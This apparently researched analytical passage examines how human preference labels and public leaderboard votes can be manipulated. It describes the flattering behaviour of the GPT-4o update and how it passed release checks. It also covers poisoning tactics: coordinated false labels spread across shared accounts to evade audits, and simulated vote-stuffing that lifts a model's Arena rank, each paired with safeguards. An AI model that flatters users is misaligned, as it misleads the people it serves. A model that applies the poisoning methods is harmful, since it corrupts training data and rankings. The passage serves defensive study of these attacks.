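Auditors who know there is something to find have a reason to keep looking. In a routine audit, most models are presumably clean, and a tester who finds nothing can't tell whether the model is clean or she examined it the wrong way. She may also stop too early after finding odd behavior unrelated to manipulation, since every large model has some. Testers can miss even a widespread fault when they are testing for other things, as happened when OpenAI's pre-release checks failed to stop an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

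False alarms would be less of a burden in an audit of models than in a review of labels. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a screen of 26 million clean pairs flags 1.3 million of them, while a developer who audits ten clean models a year would investigate one false alarm every two years on average. The developer can therefore use a sensitive audit, and two hours of an expert's time for a handful of models is not much.

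An audit also can't establish why a model favours Northgate. The cause might be false labels, honest enthusiasm or something in the earlier training text. But the audit gives the developer a name to look for, which her label reviewers didn't have. She can then check whether disagreements over the savings labels lean towards Northgate, and see which accounts supplied the labels that favour it.

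## Cases from annotation work, user votes and public rankings

A developer who has traced suspicious labels to a group of accounts still has to find out who was using the accounts and why. This can be hard, judging by news reports of annotation contractors who hand their work to a chatbot, work under someone else's name or submit gibberish, mostly for money. In the best-documented case involving user votes, the GPT-4o update of April 2025, apparently sincere votes helped make a released model worse. For public rankings, the evidence is a simulation built on real votes.

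### Contractors who used AI, and one who chose the worst answer

*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, covers contractors who rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers. It draws on internal documents and interviews with anonymous contractors, and the two support different claims.

According to the documents, contractors must not use AI for their work, and some contractors review the work of others, partly to catch those who do. Reviewers may not use AI either, even to translate or correct their comments, and they may not use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. They have to judge the overall pattern of a person's work rather than a single clue, and they must not tell the person what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide their AI use. One document indicates that more than ten thousand contractors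 work across various projects.

In the interviews, two contractors said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one contractor said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI and showed Cox what they said was their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Reviewers also post examples in chat channels and ask each other whether AI wrote them. One contractor said the answer is usually yes, though reviewers who agree that a text looks artificial may all be wrong. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, confirmed that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it removes anyone it catches. None of these accounts includes a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

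Reviewers look for signs that include repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. A preference label contains no text, so if a contractor only chooses between A and B, the reviewer has little evidence except the timing and the choices.

One of Cox's sources, a contractor who had worked for various AI companies, described something closer to manipulation. They said they either chose answers at random or deliberately chose the worst one, because they wanted to sabotage the training. They weren't sure it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. This single anonymous account is evidence that individual sabotage happens, but not of coordination or of any effect on a model.

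Such a contractor should be easy to catch. If half of their labels were random and half were reversed, they would disagree with a gold set 60 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the honest accounts in the earlier example. About 27 checks would be enough to tell the two apart. Someone promoting Northgate would label honestly on every other subject, so they would look far more reliable.

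The contractor's doubt about the effect is reasonable if hundreds of people judge the same pair, because the majority then outvotes one false choice. If only one person judges each pair, the false label enters the training data. Even then, choosing the worst answer on every subject pushes the model towards generally poor answers. Ordinary benchmarks are designed to detect this, and honest labels on the same subjects counteract it.

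### Spam that companies paid for

The magazine *Inc.* obtained internal documents from Scale AI, a large annotation company, about a programme in which experts were supposed to help train Google's AI systems. According to Futurism's summary, contractors flooded the programme between March 2023 and April 2024 with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT, and many of them still got paid.

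A Scale AI spokesperson disputed the story in a statement quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), saying that it contained many inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before customers received anything. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can pay for bad work and delete it afterwards. *Inc.* raised the question of whether bad data had reached Google, and Scale AI's denial is the only direct answer in these two sources.

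The spammers wanted the pay, so their work doesn't count as manipulated feedback under the test in the first section. A careful manipulator would also write better text. But a platform that paid for gibberish can't have been checking much before it paid, and a well-written false answer would have passed more easily.

TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 Scale AI project documents, thousands of pages in all, that anyone with the link could open. They included confidential instruction manuals for Google projects, and outsiders could edit some of the files. If the editable files included labelling instructions, an outsider could have edited them to change what honest annotators marked as better. A reviewer who checked the labels against the altered instructions would have approved them.

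### Borrowed accounts and stolen identities

One person can work through several accounts, which is a more serious weakness for anyone trying to detect coordination. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market on Facebook and WhatsApp for accounts on annotation platforms, including Prolific, where several of the rater studies recruited their participants, and Scale AI's Outlier.

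The market exists because Outlier pays much more in Europe and the United States than in Kenya or India. The account's owner signs up with a real phone number and identity document. Someone else does the work through a residential proxy, which makes the connection appear to come from a home in the owner's country, and the two split the pay.

Reporters using a Spanish phone number tried to buy an Outlier account. A seller who called himself Felix and claimed to obtain ten accounts a day began opening one in a reporter's assumed name. The reporters stopped when Outlier's system asked for a photo ID, so they didn't find out whether the identity check would have worked. They also paid another seller $100 for an account and received nothing. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate their supply, and some may be swindling would-be annotators.

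The platforms do catch some of these accounts. One man, who said he managed a team of workers in Kenya, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. He was sure the proxies weren't the reason but couldn't work out what was. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors behaviour in real time. Keeping the detection details secret seems sensible, for the same reason that OpenAI's reviewers don't explain their suspicions.

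If the manager was telling the truth, one person controlled 40 accounts that were supposed to belong to 40 people. He wanted the wages, but someone promoting Northgate could use the same arrangement. By falsifying five savings labels from each account, that person could put 200 false labels in the data and escape an audit that checks each contributor separately. The developer would have to notice that the accounts shared something, such as a device or a payment destination. Annotation companies hold that information, but a developer who receives only weekly batches of labels may never see it.

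High-quality work can also hide a worker's false identity. In Forbes' *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi*, a Croatian-language article on Mercor, five former employees describe suspicions dating back to November 2024 that North Korean operatives were working for the company under stolen identities. Some of the suspected operatives had allegedly worked on projects for American AI laboratories such as Anthropic. People inside the company considered them among the best at programming tasks, and one source recalled 80-hour weeks and exceptionally good code. Mercor dismissed one of the first suspects, a trusted project leader, after its fraud-detection systems confirmed the suspicion.

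One former employee had noticed in a video interview that an applicant who should have been at home was sitting in what looked like an office, with several people behind him wearing identical headsets. Another applicant's video showed the same room from a different angle. Mercor then tested several identity-checking systems and set up an anti-fraud team, and it now uses Persona, an identity-verification company.

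Quality checks could not have exposed these people, because their work was excellent. The second video was a strong clue only because the same employee had seen the first, which is also the main argument for showing a reviewer related labels together.

Former employees told Forbes that the manager of Mercor's Anthropic account had hired his father and brother as experts and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Someone reported him after it emerged that contractors had received more than Mercor had billed Anthropic for some projects. Mercor says that it recovered the money and that clients lost nothing. A former employee told Gazetteer, a San Francisco news site, that the father had done most of the work on a project that required PhD-level expertise.

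If that is true, the father may have been competent, but the client got less independent judgement than it expected. Collecting labels from several experts reduces individual error only if they really are several people. The problem seems to have been discovered through the billing, without anyone finding fault with the data.

Identity checks that worked at first can also become unreliable if the data behind them is stolen. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* describes a data breach at Mercor that appears to include identity documents and recordings of contractors' faces and voices. Someone with these might be able to impersonate an expert the company has already verified. A hacking group claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, a figure Mercor has not confirmed.

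### How the GPT-4o update passed its checks

Nothing in OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o case suggests that anyone organised the votes, so identity fraud does not appear to have played a part. The case still shows how a large developer's review points performed when feedback helped make a model worse.

OpenAI's two accounts explain the cause slightly differently. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer account of 2 May 2025, it attributed the problem to several changes, including the new vote signal, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account reports a version trained with everything except the vote signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery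 came from the votes.

Before the release, OpenAI had three sources of evidence about the model's general behaviour:

| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared test questions | Generally good results, but no test used in release decisions tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users | The users seemed to like it |
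| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |

OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, but the ones that could block a release mostly covered harm caused by malicious users. The company then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores because of the testers' impressions. It released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

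The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and users' reactions had made it clear that the model was too flattering. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The model, which had 500 million weekly users, was noticeably flattering for most of five days.

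The A/B test was a weaker check than it looks because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. If users tend to reward flattery, their votes make the model more flattering in training and then make the flattering model look better in the test. Agreement between the training feedback and the test results may therefore reflect the same bias in both.

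The expert testers came closest to finding the sycophancy, though nobody had asked them to look for it and they had no measurement to support their impression. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the scores look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users. These changes are sensible, but the most specific one, the sycophancy test, targets a fault the company now knows about.

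An A/B test might have one advantage against manipulated votes. A small random group of users would probably contain few of the manipulators, so its votes would be mostly honest. But suppose only one conversation in 1,000 concerns savings, and the manipulated answers lower users' approval of those conversations from 80 to 60 percent. Overall approval would then fall by 0.02 percentage points, and detecting that would take more than 40 million votes by the NIST formula used earlier. The developer would have to look at savings conversations separately.

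Expert testers would have the same difficulty with Northgate, because they would have no chance to notice the problem unless they asked about savings. GPT-4o's flattery could appear in a conversation on almost any subject, so anyone who talked to the model for a while had a chance to notice it.

Withdrawing the model worked because OpenAI still had an earlier version that behaved better. If manipulators had been voting for several months, the earlier version might already favour Northgate somewhat, and the developer would have to restore an even older version or retrain without the suspect votes.

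### Adding votes to a public ranking

A higher rank on Arena, the public ranking site, can bring a developer customers and investment. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to score each model instead of each answer.

*Leaderboard Hacking* used a public dataset of about 100,000 real Arena votes on 55 models to calculate how a manipulator's added votes would change the rankings. Fewer than 2,000 added votes, under 2 percent of the total, could raise any of a fairly large group of models two or three places. Models just below a cluster of close rivals moved most easily.

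A rough calculation suggests why so few votes can matter. On average, each model in the dataset took part in about 3,600 comparisons. Suppose one model has won 50 percent of its comparisons and the model ranked above it has won 51 percent of the same number, against similar opponents. The lower model needs only 74 extra wins to overtake the higher one. If Arena pairs models at random, though, any given model appears in about 1 comparison in 27, so a manipulator would have to go through about 2,000 comparisons to cast those 74 votes.

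He needn't waste the others. Every model's score depends on the scores of its opponents, so a vote against a rival can help his model even when his model isn't in the comparison. In one version of the simulation, he votes for his model when it appears and otherwise for the weaker of the two. Larger efforts, with up to 10,000 added votes or ten added copies of a model, produced larger changes:

| What the manipulator does | Largest rise | Proposed safeguard |
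|---|---|---|
| Calculates which vote helps most in each comparison | 20 places | Block bots, and stop visitors viewing many comparisons without voting |
| Follows the simple voting rule above | 15 places | The same |
| Asks questions only in an area where the model does well | 15 places | Group the questions and give each group equal weight |
| Enters copies of a model that beats the rivals but loses to his | 15 places | Limit similar entries, and give less weight to wins by low-ranked models |
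| Enters copies and also chooses the questions | 45 places | Combine the measures in the two rows above |

For the voting attacks, *Leaderboard Hacking* also suggests having voters log in and verify their identities, then looking for anyone whose votes always help the same model, since an honest voter's choices should sometimes hurt it. Manipulators are harder to detect this way if they spread their votes over many people or sometimes vote honestly. Verified identities may also be for sale, as annotator accounts are.

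The other safeguards also work only partly. Giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models reduced the largest rise that added copies could produce from 15 places to 8, but the average possible rise increased from 2.74 to 2.81 places. Grouping questions by language would stop someone who always asks in Hungarian, but that person could choose another category. When the researchers sorted questions by features such as creativity and mathematics, models still rose by up to 14 places.

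These figures come from a simulation, and for ethical reasons the researchers didn't test the manipulation on the live site. Their main voting results assume that the manipulator knows which models wrote the answers, although Arena filters out answers that reveal the models' names. The researchers could identify open models with a precision above 80 percent by calculating how likely each candidate was to have written the answer. For closed models, they compared wording and were right only about 40 to 50 percent of the time. Models in second to fourth place, where a rise is presumably worth most, were also harder to move.

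Bradley-Terry rankings are closely related to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points based on how many others each voter ranks below them. Kiribati uses the Borda count for some elections, and the paper cites research that found both strategic voting and strategic nomination of extra candidates there.

### How ranking votes differ from training data

The live Arena ranking for text has more than 5 million votes. In the simulations, the number of manipulated votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so a rise of two or three places that took 2,000 votes in a dataset of 100,000 would take about 100,000 votes on the live ranking.

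In the training experiments on narrow changes, by contrast, the number of false examples mattered more than their share of the data, probably because honest feedback on other subjects did little to counteract them. A ranking combines votes on all subjects into one score per model, so an honest vote on a cooking question still offsets a false vote on a savings question. Having more data therefore protects a ranking better than it protects a training set.

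Mistakes in a ranking are also easier to correct. The site can delete suspicious votes and recalculate the scores, while a developer who finds false labels after training may have to train the model again. Arena votes can change a model's rank, but they won't make it recommend Northgate unless somebody trains on them.

Some people do train models on these votes. The study by Wen and colleagues, for example, used a reward model trained on Arena votes. Every vote in the training data for a favoured model's worse answer is a label flip. A reward model might then learn to give higher scores to whatever distinguishes that model's writing, even though the manipulator only wanted a higher ranking for it. The prompts can also introduce bias. *Leaderboard Hacking* notes that if developers reuse prompts from a manipulated ranking to test new models, those tests will favour models similar to the one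 the manipulator promoted.

### Why the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence

None of these reports documents a confirmed case in which people coordinated false preference labels or votes and changed a model in public use as a result. The contractor who chose the worst answers acted alone, by their own account. Groups were involved in the false identities and shared accounts, but apparently they did it for pay.

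This offers little comfort, because most of what the public knows about fraud in annotation work came from leaked documents and from workers who talked to journalists. Developers also can't disclose incidents that their suppliers haven't told them about. Two sources told Forbes about the overpayments on Mercor's Anthropic projects, and Anthropic reportedly hadn't known about the incident.

The effect might not attract attention either. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because so many encountered it. If a model recommended Northgate somewhat more often than it should, the recommendation would look like an ordinary judgment about banks, and each user would see only one or two of the model's answers. Successful screening can also go unreported, since a developer who deletes a batch of odd labels before training may never learn whether anyone planted them.

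How much weight to give the absence of reported cases depends on how likely a successful campaign is to become public. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that such a campaign has already succeeded somewhere. If nine in ten successful campaigns would become public, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 2 percent. If one in ten would, the estimate should fall only to about 18 percent. The second assumption seems closer to the truth for a campaign that makes a narrow change, though nobody has measured it.

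The silence isn't evidence that hidden campaigns exist. Annotators can make money from their accounts more easily by doing the work badly or having someone else do it. A bank that wants chatbots to recommend it might also find it simpler to publish flattering web pages and hope that models learn from them.

To confirm a case, someone would have to connect the accounts to an organiser and show that their labels had entered the training data. They would then have to train a comparable model without those labels and see whether the preference for Northgate disappeared. Only the developer could do most of this, and only if it had recorded which account supplied each label.
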